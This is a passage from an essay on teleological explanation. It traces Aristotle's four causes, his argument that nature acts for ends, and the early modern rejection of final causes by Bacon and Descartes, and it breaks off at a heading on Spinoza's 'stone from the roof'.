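# Explaining things by their causes and by their purposes: Aristotle's four causes in designed and evolved systems

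## Four kinds of answer to the question why

A teleological explanation cites what a thing or process is for. The stock example from biology is "the heart is there to pump blood", and an everyday one is "she walks to keep fit". The name comes from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. A more familiar kind of explanation cites whatever brought the thing about, such as the growth of a heart in an embryo. Philosophers have argued for some 2,400 years about how the two kinds are related, and about whether purposes explain anything beyond the actions of creatures that have them. Much of the vocabulary comes from Aristotle (384–322 BC), who sorted the answers to why-questions into four kinds, the "four causes". The problem already appears in the work of his teacher, Plato.

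### Socrates in prison

In Plato's *Phaedo*, translated by Harold North Fowler in 1914, Socrates talks with friends in prison shortly before his execution. He recalls hearing someone read from a book by Anaxagoras, an earlier philosopher who held that mind arranges all things. Socrates expected that a mind would arrange each thing as it is best for it to be, so to explain why the earth is round or flat, or in the center, he would only have to learn why that was best. He eagerly read the books, but found that Anaxagoras made no use of mind and explained things by air, ether and water.

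Socrates imagines someone explaining why he is sitting in prison by describing his body. His bones are hard and have joints, and his sinews contract and relax, so he can bend his legs and sit. All of that is true, but it leaves out the reason he is there, which is that the Athenians thought it best to condemn him and he thought it best to stay and take the penalty. Otherwise, he says, his bones and sinews "would have been in Megara or Boeotia long ago", neighboring territories where he might have fled.

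Plato's Socrates accepts that he could not do what he thinks right without his bones. But he distinguishes a cause from "the thing without which the cause could never be a cause", and complains that most people call the second a cause.

This argument about Socrates is hard to fault. The same bones and sinews could have taken him to Megara, so they don't settle whether he stays or goes. He has a similar worry about arithmetic. Bringing two things together makes two, and so does splitting one thing. Yet joining and splitting are opposites, and he cannot see how opposite operations could both cause the same result. Bailey (2014) compares the explanations Socrates rejects in the *Phaedo* with those he accepts, and the rejected ones include both the bones and sinews and this explanation of two.

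But Socrates had wanted the same sort of answer for the earth, the sun and the moon, and the argument is much less helpful there, because a man in prison is moved by his opinion about what is best, while the earth has no opinions. Socrates admits that he never found a teacher of such a cause and could not discover it himself. He falls back on what he calls a second voyage, in which he explains that beautiful things are beautiful through beauty itself. Vlastos (1969), in *Reasons and Causes in the Phaedo*, argues that this second voyage is a different kind of inquiry and that Socrates has, for the time being, stopped looking for purposes in nature.

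The two kinds of explanation that Socrates distinguishes also apply to ordinary objects such as a kitchen knife. Its edge is sharp because a cutler ground it on a stone, which explains what brought the edge about. It is also sharp because the knife is for cutting, which explains what the edge is for. Both explanations are true, and someone could know everything about grinding without knowing why anyone grinds knives. The knife's purpose isn't mysterious, because people who want to cut things make and use knives, but a heart's purpose can't be explained in this way.

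### The four causes

Aristotle begins his discussion of causes in the second book of the *Physics* by saying that people do not think they know a thing until they have grasped the "why" of it. He calls what they must grasp an *aitia* (plural *aitiai*), which translators render as "cause". The Greek word is broader than the English one, since an *aitia* is whatever correctly answers a why-question. Vlastos illustrates the difference with four examples adapted from Aristotle. The Persians invaded Attica because the Athenians had raided Sardis. The statue is heavy because it is bronze. A man walks after dinner because of his health. The angle in a semicircle is a right angle because it equals half of two right angles. Greek speakers could use *aitia* in all four cases, but English speakers would readily say "cause" only of the raid.

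Aristotle's own list, in the third chapter, has four entries. The questions in the table follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality*.

| Cause | Definition | Question | Aristotle's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | That out of which a thing comes to be, and which persists in it | What is it made out of? | The bronze of a statue, the letters of a syllable |
| Formal | What the thing is: its structure or essence | What is it? | The ratio 2:1, for the octave |
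| Efficient | The primary source of a change, or of a coming to rest | Where does the change come from? | The father of a child, the giver of advice |
| Final | The end, or that for the sake of which a thing exists or happens | What is its good? | Health, for walking |

Aristotle's material causes need not be physical stuff, since letters count as the material cause of syllables. The final cause covers intermediate steps too, so purging, drugs and surgical instruments are all for the sake of health. Aristotle also equates the end with the good of whatever leads up to it, whether that good is real or only apparent. Two things can cause each other without circularity, as when hard work is the source of the change that produces fitness and fitness is the end for which the work is done.

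Aristotle scatters his examples. Stein (2011) points out in *Causation and Explanation in Aristotle* that the habit of illustrating all four causes with one statue goes back to late antiquity, but it is still the quickest way to introduce them. Suppose a sculptor casts a statue in bronze. The bronze is the material cause in two ways: the finished statue consists of it, and it undergoes the change when the sculptor melts it and pours it into a mold. The shape of the statue is the formal cause, and the art of bronze-casting is the efficient cause. The final cause depends on what is being explained. The sculptor prepares the mold and melts the metal for the sake of the statue, so the statue is the end of the production. If the question is why there should be a statue at all, the final cause is a further purpose, and Stein suggests the commemoration of a victory.

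Stein thinks the example misleads as much as it helps, mainly because it makes form look like mere shape. For Aristotle, the form of a thing is whatever makes it the kind of thing it is. The soul is the form of a living body, and a constitution is the form of a state.

A heart illustrates the four causes better than a statue can. (The physiology here is modern. Aristotle did not know that blood circulates.) Its material cause is muscle and other tissue. Its efficient cause is the development of the embryo, which goes back to the parents. Its final cause is pumping blood, which carries oxygen and nutrients around the body. Its formal cause is what makes this tissue a heart, namely an arrangement of chambers and valves that contracts and drives blood in one direction. It is almost impossible to describe that form without mentioning the pumping. Aristotle makes a similar point about animals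 in general at the start of *On the Generation of Animals*, where he lists the four causes and says that the final and the formal may count "pretty much as one and the same". He also says that the parts of an animal are its material, so the heart has a material cause and is also part of the animal's material cause.

### Why the art and not the artist

Aristotle thinks the most precise efficient cause of a bronze statue is the art of casting, though most people would name the sculptor. He says one should always look for the most precise cause, and gives the example of a man who builds because he is a builder, while "a builder builds in virtue of his art of building".

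According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a sculptor casting a statue applies a body of knowledge, and this knowledge, rather than the sculptor's hopes of fame or money, explains which steps turn bronze into a statue. Two sculptors with the same training but different motives would make the mold, melt the metal and pour it in the same order. Aristotle still allows explanations that cite personal wishes, because he wants general causes for general effects and particular causes for particular ones. A sculptor's taste is therefore a proper explanation of why one particular statue has a peculiar style.

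Every step in casting a statue is for the sake of the statue, and we can say so without mentioning anyone's beliefs or desires. Aristotle needs explanations by purpose to work this way because he wants to apply them to plants and animals, whose useful parts, he argues, appear too regularly to be a coincidence. The encyclopedia concludes that he does not attribute minds to nature. That seems right about the content of his explanations, but it leaves open whether a process could be directed at an end without any wishes behind it. Casting is a poor test of this, because the art of casting exists in artisans, who have wishes.

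Aristotle also separates intrinsic causes from coincidental ones to make explanations precise. Polyclitus was a sculptor and made the statue, so it is true that Polyclitus caused it. It is also true that a pale man or a musical man caused it, if he was pale or musical. Aristotle calls these coincidental causes, because being pale has nothing to do with how statues come to exist. An intrinsic cause is described in the way that explains the effect, as when we say that a sculptor made the statue. In Stein's example, a chef who is also an Elvis impersonator makes your dinner. An Elvis impersonator did cause the dinner, but his cooking explains it. Some coincidental causes are more remote than others. Aristotle allows that fresh air or the sun's heat might have had something to do with a chance recovery, but not that the patient's recent haircut did.

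Aristotle treats chance as a special case of this. In his example, a man is collecting subscriptions for a feast. He goes somewhere for another reason, happens to meet someone who owes him, and collects the money. He would have gone there to get it had he known the debtor would be there, but that was not why he went. Aristotle also gives an example without an agent, in which a tripod falls and lands on its feet, ready to sit on, though it did not fall in order to be a seat. The distinction matters for anything that looks purposeful, because a useful result can come from a process that had nothing to do with its usefulness.

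### A human being generates a human being

Aristotle says in the *Physics* that three of the four causes, the form, the end and the source of change, often coincide in living things. He often repeats the example that a human being generates a human being. The process of generation ends with a fully developed human, well after birth. To be fully developed is to have the complete human form, so the end of the process and its form are the same. The parent, who starts the process, is also a fully developed human.

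Aristotle says that the form and the end are one, while the source of the change is the same only *in species*, since the parent is not the child. Stein describes the four causes as roles and says that one thing can fill more than one of them. Aristotle wrongly thought that the father supplied the form and the mother the matter, but his observation that parent and child are the same in kind does not depend on that.

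Aristotle also distinguishes natural things from artifacts. He cites Antiphon, who said that if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not a bed. Antiphon inferred that the bed's real nature is its wood. Aristotle replies that humans come from humans, though beds do not come from beds, so by Antiphon's own test the human form has as good a claim to be a nature as the wood has.

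He uses the slogan against Empedocles, a philosopher of the previous century, who held that the human spine is divided into vertebrae because the fetus twists in the womb. Aristotle replies that the fetus must already have the power to twist in just that way, which Empedocles leaves unexplained, and that the whole process began from a parent with a human form. To understand why there are vertebrae, and why they lie as they do, one has to look at what a spine does in the life of a grown human. The reply would also apply to a better mechanism than twisting, because the mechanism's origin would still need explaining, and Aristotle would trace it to another human with the same kind of spine.

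### The eclipse

Aristotle holds that not everything has a purpose. His clearest example is an eclipse of the moon, which he says in the *Metaphysics* has no final cause. Strictly speaking, an eclipse has no matter either, because the moon undergoes the eclipse but is not the material it is made of.

The two remaining causes of a lunar eclipse, its form and its efficient cause, are also very close. An eclipse is a loss of light, but the moon can lose its light in other ways, so a proper definition has to mention the earth. The precise efficient cause is the earth's coming between the sun and the moon, since "the earth" alone does not specify what the earth is doing. Once the definition includes this cause, anyone who knows what an eclipse is will also know why it happens.

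Geometrical facts have no purposes either. Hocutt (1974) notes in *Aristotle's Four Becauses* that it makes no sense to ask what end a triangle serves by having its angles add up as they do. On Hocutt's reading of Aristotle, chance events by definition have no final cause. So the doctrine of four causes never committed Aristotle to finding a purpose behind everything, though that is probably the most common misreading of it.

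### Causes or kinds of explanation

Hocutt and Vlastos both think that the English word "cause" has badly misled readers of Aristotle. "Aristotle's so-called four 'causes' are his four 'becauses'", Vlastos writes, and he supports this with the exchanges about Sardis, the statue, the walker and the semicircle. Bronze does not cause its own weight, and one truth of geometry entails another but does not cause it. The walker's health fits the English word worst. It does not exist when he sets out, and may never exist, since he might die on the way, so it cannot cause him to walk. The causes in the English sense are his desire for health and his expectation of it, both of which he has before he leaves.

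Hocutt goes further and argues that an *aitia* is a step in a proof. In the *Posterior Analytics*, his work on scientific knowledge, Aristotle says that a cause is the middle term of a syllogism, the term that links the other two. For example, those who drink hemlock die, and Socrates drank hemlock, so Socrates died. "Drinking hemlock" is both the middle term and the efficient cause. His death can also be explained in three other ways: he was human, and humans are mortal; his body was living flesh; and his death made his enemies happy. Hocutt says each of these is an explanation in its own right. He rejects the historian W. D. Ross's claim that all four causes are necessary to produce any effect, because adding a purpose to an inadequate mechanical explanation does not improve it. The eclipse example supports Hocutt here. The Stanford Encyclopedia takes the middle position that some things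 need fewer than four causes but a full range of cases needs them all.

Hocutt admits that his account does not hold for final causes. Aristotle's syllogism for the walker is this: walking after dinner keeps food from coming back up; keeping food down is healthy; therefore walking is healthy. This explains why walking is healthy but not why the man walks, and health is in the conclusion when it should be the middle term. Aristotle tries to fix this by treating "keeping food down" as a sort of definition of health and swapping the two terms. Hocutt objects that if such swaps are allowed, every proof is circular. He thinks Aristotle confused explaining an action with giving a reason for it, since health is a reason why the man should walk, whether or not it is why he does.

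Hocutt grants that a misfit this large would ordinarily refute an interpretation. He defends his own by saying that Aristotle at least believed that final causes fit the pattern. This defense is weak, because the one cause that does not fit is the one people argue about.

Other readers have looked for intermediate positions. Stein counts Moravcsik among the many who prefer to talk of explanations, and places Moravcsik's *Aristotle on adequate explanations* (1974) near a compromise on which all four causes are really types of efficient cause, with formal, material or purposive aspects. Hennig (2022), in *Aitiai as Middle Terms*, starts from the same definition as Hocutt but reaches a stranger conclusion, that to state the *aitia* of a thing is to describe the same thing in a more illuminating way. A thing and its *aitiai* are therefore one thing under different descriptions. This account fits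 the eclipse very well but is harder to apply to the hemlock.

Stein is not persuaded that "explanation" is a better word than "cause". Aristotle's list contains pieces of bronze, builders and goals, none of which is a sentence or an argument. Poison both causes and explains a patient's symptoms, so calling something an explanation does not show that it isn't a cause. Even if the four were only ways in which people explain things, something would have to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, and Stein doubts that anything could except facts about how things in the world depend on each other. Stein attributes the absurd picture of a future state that pulls the present toward it to treating a final cause as a peculiar sort of efficient cause, a confusion that Aristotle is the least likely person to make.

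In 2011 Stein left open whether Aristotle's four kinds of cause come from the grammar of "why" or from thinking about causation itself. Judging by a 2024 review in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, Stein's later book, *Causality and causal explanation in Aristotle*, argues that they come from thinking about causation and owe little to grammar. Stein calls efficient and material causes "origin-dominant" because the causal link depends on what is present before the change. Final causes, and formal causes in the growth of living things, are "end-dominant" because the link depends on the result.

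Vlastos is surely right about the Greek word, but that doesn't settle whether ends are part of how the world works. If the four causes are ways of answering the question why, then "the heart is for pumping" might be a good answer that ordinary earlier causes make true, just as the walker's desire makes it true that he walks for his health. Stein's later reading commits Aristotle to more, since it gives the result of a change a causal role of its own. On either reading, the heart's purpose is harder to explain than the walker's, because the heart has no desires.

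### The standing complaints

Biologists often talk about what organs are for, but some have never been comfortable doing so. *Teleological Notions in Biology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists five reasons, four identified by the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr in 1988 and a fifth added by Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff in 1995. Critics say that explanations by purpose assume a special life-force, require causes that come after their effects, conflict with explanation by mechanism, assume a mind where there is none, and cannot be tested empirically.

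In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, vitalists argued that physical properties could not account for the goal-directed organization of living things, and that some vital force must also be involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces the idea into the twentieth century, to Henri Bergson's *élan vital* and the biologist Hans Driesch's "entelechy". Vitalism has since fallen out of favor, and people who say that hearts are for pumping seldom have any such force in mind.

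The charge of backward causation is more serious. Garson illustrates it with the kidney, which must already be part of the organism before it can filter blood, so it is hard to see how filtering blood could explain why the kidney is there. The walker's health raises the same problem, which is solved there because his desire for health comes before the walk. Explaining the kidney by an earlier plan or wish would assume a mind where there is none, which is another complaint on the list. Much of the difficulty in this subject is avoiding one of these charges without incurring the other. Plato was willing to accept a mind, and in the *Timaeus* he has a divine craftsman build the world and its creatures. Aristotle located the end inside the growing organism instead.

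Mayr derived the conflict with mechanism from the first two objections, so anyone who can explain organs by purpose without a life-force or backward causation has answered it as well. The status of untestability is less settled. An earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry presented it as a consequence of the other objections, in which case answering them answers it too. The current version lists it separately, which is more worrying, because a claim about what an organ is for could involve no spirits or minds and still be impossible to check. Biologists do at least treat such claims as open to evidence. Gazelles sometimes leap stiffly into the air when a predator is near, a behavior known as stotting. In 1986 the biologist Tim Caro compared hypotheses about its function and judged that the best candidate was still that it signals to the predator that the gazelle has seen it.

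## Aristotle's argument that nature acts for ends

Hearts have no desires, and Aristotle did not think that nature has any, so he needed another reason to say that the parts of animals exist for a purpose. He gives his main argument in *Physics* II.8, beginning with the case against his view, which he presents so fairly that some readers will find it more convincing than his answer.

### Rain, teeth and man-faced oxen

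Aristotle asks why the parts of animals could not come about as rain does, without a purpose. Rain falls because vapor rises, cools and turns into water, not in order to make the corn grow, though the corn grows as a result. If the same rain rots the grain on someone's threshing floor, nobody thinks it fell in order to do that. Likewise, front teeth might come up sharp and back teeth broad because their materials make them do so, and the animal then happens to be able to bite and chew. The same could hold for every part that seems to have a purpose. Creatures whose parts all came together as if for an end survived, and the others "perished and continue to perish", as Empedocles said of his oxen with human faces.

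Empedocles, who held that everything consists of earth, air, fire and water, may not have held quite this view of animals, so Scharle (2015), in *Man from man but not bed from bed*, speaks of an "Empedoclean opponent". Rossi (2010), in *Aristóteles y la lluvia, una vez más*, thinks that Aristotle composed the puzzle himself, partly because its account of rain is Aristotle's own. In his *Meteorology*, the sun's heat draws moisture up, and the moisture condenses and falls when the heat leaves it. The puzzle is awkward for Aristotle because he agrees with the opponent about how rain falls.

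Olesiak (2015), in *Necessity and the Physicalist Account in Aristotle's Physics*, reconstructs the theory behind the example. On this theory, each element has its own nature, so water falls and fire rises, but an ox has no nature beyond the sum of what its elements do. Its teeth therefore grow by necessity. They are useful by coincidence, because the causes that make them sharp are separate from the causes that determine the animal's diet. The opponent can consistently hold both claims, since the necessity concerns the teeth themselves and the coincidence concerns their fit with the food.

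### The reply from regularity

Aristotle answers that "it is impossible that this should be the true view". Scharle breaks his reasoning into steps, which in slightly simplified form are these:

1. Things such as teeth come about either by coincidence or for the sake of something.
2. They come about in the same way always, or for the most part.
3. Nothing that comes about by coincidence does that.
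4. So they come about for the sake of something.
5. They come about by nature, as the opponent agrees.
6. So some things that come about by nature are for the sake of something.

Aristotle supports the claim that coincidences are not regular with an example from the weather. Nobody calls frequent rain in winter a coincidence, but people would call frequent rain in the hottest weeks of summer one. The opponent can also grant that teeth come about "by nature", because he takes that to mean the nature of the elements. Since the argument is valid, he has to reject one of the other premises to avoid the conclusion.

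The choice between coincidence and purpose looks too narrow, even by Aristotle's standards. Lunar eclipses recur reliably but have no purpose. Scharle takes another example, bile, from Aristotle's biology. The liver produces bile as a by-product, and a healthier liver produces less of it, so the animal's nature does not aim at bile, but bile is no coincidence either. Scharle replies that the premise covers only things that look purposeful, as teeth do. The opponent admits that they look purposeful and offers coincidence as the alternative, so only those two options are under discussion.

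This rescues the premise but weakens the argument. If the choice is only between the explanations offered in the fourth century BC, a later explanation can overturn the result, as natural selection eventually did. Aristotle's opponent already had part of that explanation. On his view, chance produces the arrangements and death removes the bad ones, so useful teeth would be regular today even if they were once rare.

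This possibility also raises a problem for the claim about regularity, as Scharle explains. If "always or for the most part" covers all of time, the opponent will deny that teeth have always grown as they do now. If it covers only the present, he will agree about the teeth but reply that something now regular could have begun as a coincidence. Either way, Aristotle seems to assume what he has to prove. Some commentators accept that he does. John Cooper, for example, holds that the argument depends on Aristotle's belief that species are eternal and so never arose.

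Scharle tries to do better by taking the winter rain as a model. Rain falls when the sun recedes in winter, and the water evaporates when the sun returns in summer, supplying the next winter's rain. Animals perpetuate themselves in a similar way, by reproducing. The opponent already agrees that winter rain is no coincidence, so he should say the same of animals. This ingenious reading explains why Aristotle brings up the weather. But the opponent said that rain falls *of necessity*, so he can agree that neither rain nor reproduction is a coincidence and still deny that either is for anything.

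Aristotle has a better point a few lines later, when he says that on the opponent's view anything might have come from the seeds. If one ox survives because it happens to be well formed, that explains nothing about its calves unless oxen breed true, and the opponent has not said why they do. Aristotle also asks whether there were once vines with olive heads, just as the opponent supposes there were oxen with human faces. He thinks the idea absurd, but an opponent who accepts the oxen has no obvious reason to reject the vines.

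### Proof or best explanation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Aristotle's argument from regularity offers purpose as the best explanation and is not a proof that nature has final causes. Animals' teeth regularly suit their food, and calling this a coincidence leaves it unexplained. This reading is charitable, since Aristotle's word "impossible" is strong for such an inference, but it puts the argument in its most defensible form. It was reasonable to prefer purpose to luck when luck was the only other explanation available.

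The rest of the chapter offers further support, mostly from comparisons with craft. Aristotle says that if a house could grow, it would grow in the same order that builders put it up, each step for the sake of the next. He infers that since craft is for an end, nature is too. This inference only works for someone who already thinks that the order of growth and the order of building have the same explanation. Swallows and spiders are better evidence, because they make nests and webs without craft, inquiry or deliberation. Aristotle then moves by small steps to plants, which grow leaves to shade their fruit and send their roots down for nourishment. At the least, these cases show that a creature can act in a useful, orderly way without having a plan.

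Aristotle also argues from mistakes. When a doctor pours out the wrong dose, it is wrong only because the doctor had an aim. Aristotle likewise treats deformed animals as failures to reach an end. On his opponent's theory, an ox with a human face is unlucky and short-lived, but it hasn't failed to be anything. People ordinarily think a blind eye is defective, not just different from other eyes, and anyone who rejects ends has to explain that judgment or give it up.

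### Does it rain for the corn?

If winter rain is not a coincidence, and whatever is not a coincidence is for something, then winter rain is for something. The only benefit Aristotle has mentioned is the corn. David Furley concluded in 1985 that Aristotle thinks it rains for the crops, and David Sedley argued in 1991 that Aristotle thinks purposes in nature center on human beings. Knoll (2022) defends Sedley's view in *Teleology in Aristotle's Practical Philosophy*. There is some support for it outside the *Physics*. Bodnár (2005) notes in *Teleology across natures* that in Aristotle's *Politics* plants exist for the sake of animals and animals for the sake of humans, which the internal natures of plants and animals can't explain on their own.

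Others find no such doctrine in this chapter. Rossi points out that the *Meteorology* explains rain without mentioning crops, and that the whole second book of the *Physics* treats a thing's nature as a source of change within it. Even if rain has an end, that end need not be growing corn. *Elemental Teleology and an Interpretation of the Rainfall Example in Physics 2.8* (Kinlaw, 2008) argues that the elements move only to reach their proper places, which is why water falls. Scharle holds that winter rain has its end in the yearly cycle.

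A review of *Being, Nature, and Life in Aristotle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, by one of Sedley's critics, adds an argument from Aristotle's theory of science. Aristotle lets one science borrow explanations from another only if it is subordinate to the other, as the study of rainbows is to optics. Meteorology is not a branch of agriculture, so it cannot borrow explanations from it. The reviewer also finds almost nothing in the biological works to support Sedley. The usual exception is the shark, whose mouth, according to Aristotle, is inconveniently placed on its underside partly to spare other species.

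These critics seem right about the rain, but their view creates a difficulty for Aristotle's argument. Corn does well after winter rain every year, so if Aristotle agrees that this benefit is a coincidence, he has accepted a regular coincidence, which he says cannot exist. Mariska Leunissen has suggested that the regular benefit does have a purpose, but that the purpose belongs to the farmers, who use winter rain to grow their crops. The opponent could say the same about teeth, that animals simply use whatever teeth they have. This is less convincing, since a lion can't choose its diet the way a farmer chooses when to sow.

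### The saw and the wall

The opponent treats necessity and purpose as competing explanations. In the next chapter, Aristotle tries to combine them. He first caricatures the opponent as someone who explains a house wall by saying that the stones sank to the bottom because they are heavy, the earth settled above them, and the wood ended up on top because it is lightest. Aristotle replies that the wall could not exist without such materials, but that it exists to shelter and guard things.

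Aristotle illustrates hypothetical necessity, the necessity of a means given an end, with a saw. A saw needs teeth of a certain kind to do its cutting, and only iron will make such teeth, so a saw must be iron if it is to cut. *On the Parts of Animals* gives a similar example, in which an axe must be hard to split wood and must therefore be bronze or iron. Strictly, the end requires hardness, and any material that is hard enough will do. Aristotle applies the idea directly to bodies, which he regards as instruments with work to do.

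In geometry, Aristotle says, the premises necessitate the conclusion. Given what a straight line is, the angles of a triangle must add up to two right angles. For things that come about for an end, the end necessitates the means. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks, but a pile of bricks doesn't mean that there will be a house. Hypothetical necessity therefore runs from the end to the means, while the opponent needs the means to necessitate the end.

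Aristotle adds that the end is the starting point of the reasoning, not of the action. A builder reasons from the house back to the bricks, then works from the bricks to the house, so nothing in the future has to act on the present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, hypothetical necessity is more than a statement of the conditions a thing needs. A saw can't exist without space to occupy, but the saw doesn't explain why there is space. The saw's work does explain the iron, because the maker chose iron for that work.

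Aristotle keeps ordinary necessity alongside necessity for an end, and he says that breathing involves both. Air must flow in if we are to live, which is necessity for an end. But the alternation of heat and cooling in the body also makes the air go in and out, whether or not we benefit. This raises the question of what the purpose adds if the heating and cooling already suffice, and modern interpreters disagree about the answer.

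### The parent comes first

Aristotle also argues that the final cause comes before the efficient cause in explanation. A doctor starts from a conception of health and a builder from a picture of the house, and each step of the work follows from that. He complains that earlier philosophers explained only the steps, saying that currents of water in the body hollow out the stomach and that breath breaks open the nostrils on its way out. He compares them with a woodcarver who explains a carved hand by the strokes of his axe, which is true but leaves out why he struck where he did.

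His reply to Empedocles about the twisting fetus and the spine is an example of this. He answers the worry about backward causation by insisting that the parent exists beforehand, "not only in idea, but actually in time". The adult form that explains the embryo's vertebrae already exists in the parent.

Aristotle's answer holds up well for any particular embryo, and it is better than Empedocles' story about the womb. But the parent got its spine from its own parent, and so on back. This does not trouble Aristotle, because he thinks the species has always existed. He also says that one cannot trace the series of necessary antecedents back to an eternal starting point that determined everything after it. So he explains why humans with spines produce humans with spines, but not how spines first arose, and he denies that they ever did.

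### What a final cause is in nature

In 1976 Allan Gotthelf proposed what is probably the most influential modern reading. As Olesiak summarizes it, a thing develops for the sake of an end if it has a potential for that end which cannot be reduced to the potentials of its elements. For example, an embryo's potential to become an adult is not just a combination of what earth, air, fire and water can do by themselves. This makes purpose a fact about organisms that involves no wishes. It also makes Aristotle's view easy to refute, at least in principle, because the view would be false if chemistry were enough to explain how organisms develop.

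Cooper and David Charles give goodness more of a role. For them, roughly, part of the explanation for an animal's sharp front teeth is that being able to bite is good for the animal. Aristotle's wording supports their reading. Earlier in the *Physics*, he mocks a poet who said of a dead man that he had reached the end for which he was born, and objects that a last stage counts as an end only if it is the best. He also includes "because it is better thus" among the proper answers to the question why, where "better" means better for the nature of the thing. Similarly, he says that some parts of the human body are there because a human could not exist without them, and others because it is better to have them.

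Gotthelf can accept that the adult form is good. The disagreement is about whether its goodness explains anything or the potential is a sufficient explanation by itself. According to Olesiak, Susan Sauvé Meyer argues that Aristotle's opponent denies that animals have natures at all, rather than reducing those natures to the animals' elements. If that is right, Aristotle can answer him by showing that animals do have natures, whether or not those natures reduce to anything. Gotthelf's reading might still be true, but the argument about rain and teeth would support it less than it seems to.

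In a 1962 book, Wolfgang Wieland took the more modest view that final causes are a way of organizing inquiry. On this view, we understand a process by asking what it leads to and treating the earlier stages as steps toward that. This avoids any strange forces and fits Aristotle's habit of introducing causes as answers to questions. But it is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that nature is "a cause that operates for a purpose". It also would not have refuted Aristotle's opponent, who could have organized inquiry the same way while insisting that the teeth were luck.

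The reading that ties ends to the good fits the text best, but it doesn't explain how the goodness of biting could produce a tooth when nobody is there to notice that biting is good. This is the hardest question, and Plato had an answer to it.

### Plato's craftsman and the art in the wood

In Plato's *Timaeus*, a good god wants the world to be as good as possible, and shapes disordered material after an eternal model, as a craftsman would. He makes the spine by putting a hard casing around the marrow to protect it, and divides the casing into vertebrae, set one under another like pivots, so that the back can bend. Plato can easily explain how the good of a flexible back could produce one, because a mind saw that it was good and made it. He also gives necessity a role, since the materials have properties of their own and intelligence has to "persuade" them, for the most part, toward the best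 result.

Aristotle agrees with Plato that such order cannot be chance. According to Scharle, they disagree about whether nature must be a kind of art to produce it. An oak's growth has its source in the oak, whereas a bed is made by someone outside it. In Plato's *Laws*, a speaker claims that natural things are secondary products of art and reason. Aristotle reverses this relationship, as a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews emphasizes, because he thinks art imitates nature. Sedley, whose essay the review discusses, still thinks Aristotle's account of purposes is best understood through his training under Plato.

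Aristotle says that "art does not deliberate", and that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, it would produce ships by nature. He seems to mean that a practiced shipwright doesn't stop to decide what a hull is for, so deliberation is not what makes the work purposeful. That is plausible of a shipwright at work, but shipwrights learn their art from other people, and someone first had to work out how to make a hull watertight.

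Aristotle ends by comparing nature to a doctor who treats himself. Earlier in the book he had used the same doctor as a contrast with nature, because the doctor and the patient are the same man only by coincidence. In an oak, the thing that grows and the source of its growth are the same, and not by coincidence. The oak got that source from an acorn, the acorn came from another oak, and Aristotle thought that there had always been oaks. Because of that belief, he didn't need Plato's craftsman, and a reader who thinks that oaks had a beginning can't simply adopt his answer.

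## The rejection of final causes in early modern science

Aristotle thought that natural things such as oaks and oxen have ends of their own. By the seventeenth century, Christian philosophers had long since connected these ends to a creator, so a writer who asked for the final cause of eyelashes often meant God's reason for providing them. The founders of the new mechanical science, who wanted to explain nature by the sizes, shapes and motions of bodies, attacked final causes for different reasons. Bacon thought the search for them wasted a physicist's time, Descartes thought it was beyond human powers, and only Spinoza concluded that nature has no ends at all.

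### Eyelashes and remoras

Francis Bacon, in *The Advancement of Learning* (1605), assigned the study of Aristotle's material and efficient causes to physics and of his formal and final causes to metaphysics. Bacon accepted final causes in metaphysics, but he complained that Plato, Aristotle and the physician Galen had mixed them into physics. As a result, people who had learned that eyelashes are a hedge for the eyes, or that clouds are for watering the earth, stopped looking for what produces eyelashes and clouds. Another of his examples, that leaves are for protecting fruit, also appears in the chapter where Aristotle defends purposes in nature. Bacon compared such answers to remoras, fish that sailors believed could slow a ship by clinging to it.

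Bacon thought that eyelashes have both a final and a physical cause. They are there to protect the sight, and they grow where they do because hair tends to grow around moist openings. He says the two explanations are "true and compatible", because one states an intention and the other only a consequence. He compares God to a shrewd politician who gets other people to carry out his plans without telling them what the plans are. Bacon's physical explanation is bad, since lips are moist and hairless. But anyone can check it by looking, and may then find a better one.

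Bacon was harsher in the *Novum Organum* (1620), where he wrote that the final cause corrupts the sciences, except those concerned with human action. In an earlier aphorism of the same book, he tried to explain its appeal. He wrote that the mind cannot bear to stop at the most general facts of nature and keeps asking for something prior, until it falls back on purposes, which have more to do with human nature than with the universe. In 1623 he compared final causes to virgins consecrated to God. Lucas John Mix, quoted in Science-Education-Research's *final causes are like virgins consecrated to God*, thinks Bacon meant that they have great worth but no practical use. Later biologists, notably Darwin and T. H. Huxley, called them "barren virgins" to dismiss them as pointless.

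This is a fair point about technology. Someone who knows that fire hardens clay can make bricks, but knowing what eyelashes are for doesn't tell anyone how to grow them. Whether thinking about purposes can lead to discoveries is a separate question, and Bacon's only evidence on it is examples of people who stopped investigating too soon.

### The counsels of God

René Descartes, in the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), says that natural philosophers should examine efficient causes rather than final ones, because we should not presume to be "sharers in the counsels of Deity". The French version adds that his philosophy will reject the search for final causes entirely. He had already argued in the *Meditations* (1641) that final causes are useless in physics because a weak and limited mind cannot work out the ends of an infinite God. These arguments do not imply that God had no purposes.

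The philosopher Pierre Gassendi objected to Descartes that some purposes are obvious, and gave the valves of the heart as an example. Descartes replied that we can admire a craftsman for the skill of the work, but that this treats God as an efficient cause. He thought it did not tell us what God wanted the work for, and that in physics none of God's purposes was easier to see than the rest. This is hard to believe of a valve, because someone who finds a one-way valve in an unfamiliar pump can tell what it does there without knowing why anybody wanted a pump.

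The argument also works only if the ends of natural things are God's plans for them. It doesn't apply to Aristotle's view, in which an acorn's end is in the acorn itself. But Descartes had another reason to reject internal ends. He held that bodies are nothing but extension in length, breadth and depth, and that all the variety in matter comes from the motion of its parts. On this view, bodies have no internal ends.

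In the *Meditations*, Descartes accepted an awkward consequence of rejecting final causes. A badly made clock that tells the wrong time obeys the laws of nature as exactly as a good one does, and so does the body of a patient with dropsy, who is thirsty although drinking will do harm. If we call either defective, we are only comparing it with a good clock or a healthy body that we have in mind. Yet Descartes said that in the whole human being, mind and body together, the misleading thirst is a real error of nature, since God gave us sensations that generally help to preserve us. Here he seems to claim knowledge of one of God's purposes, although he had denied that we can know them.

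### The stone from the roof

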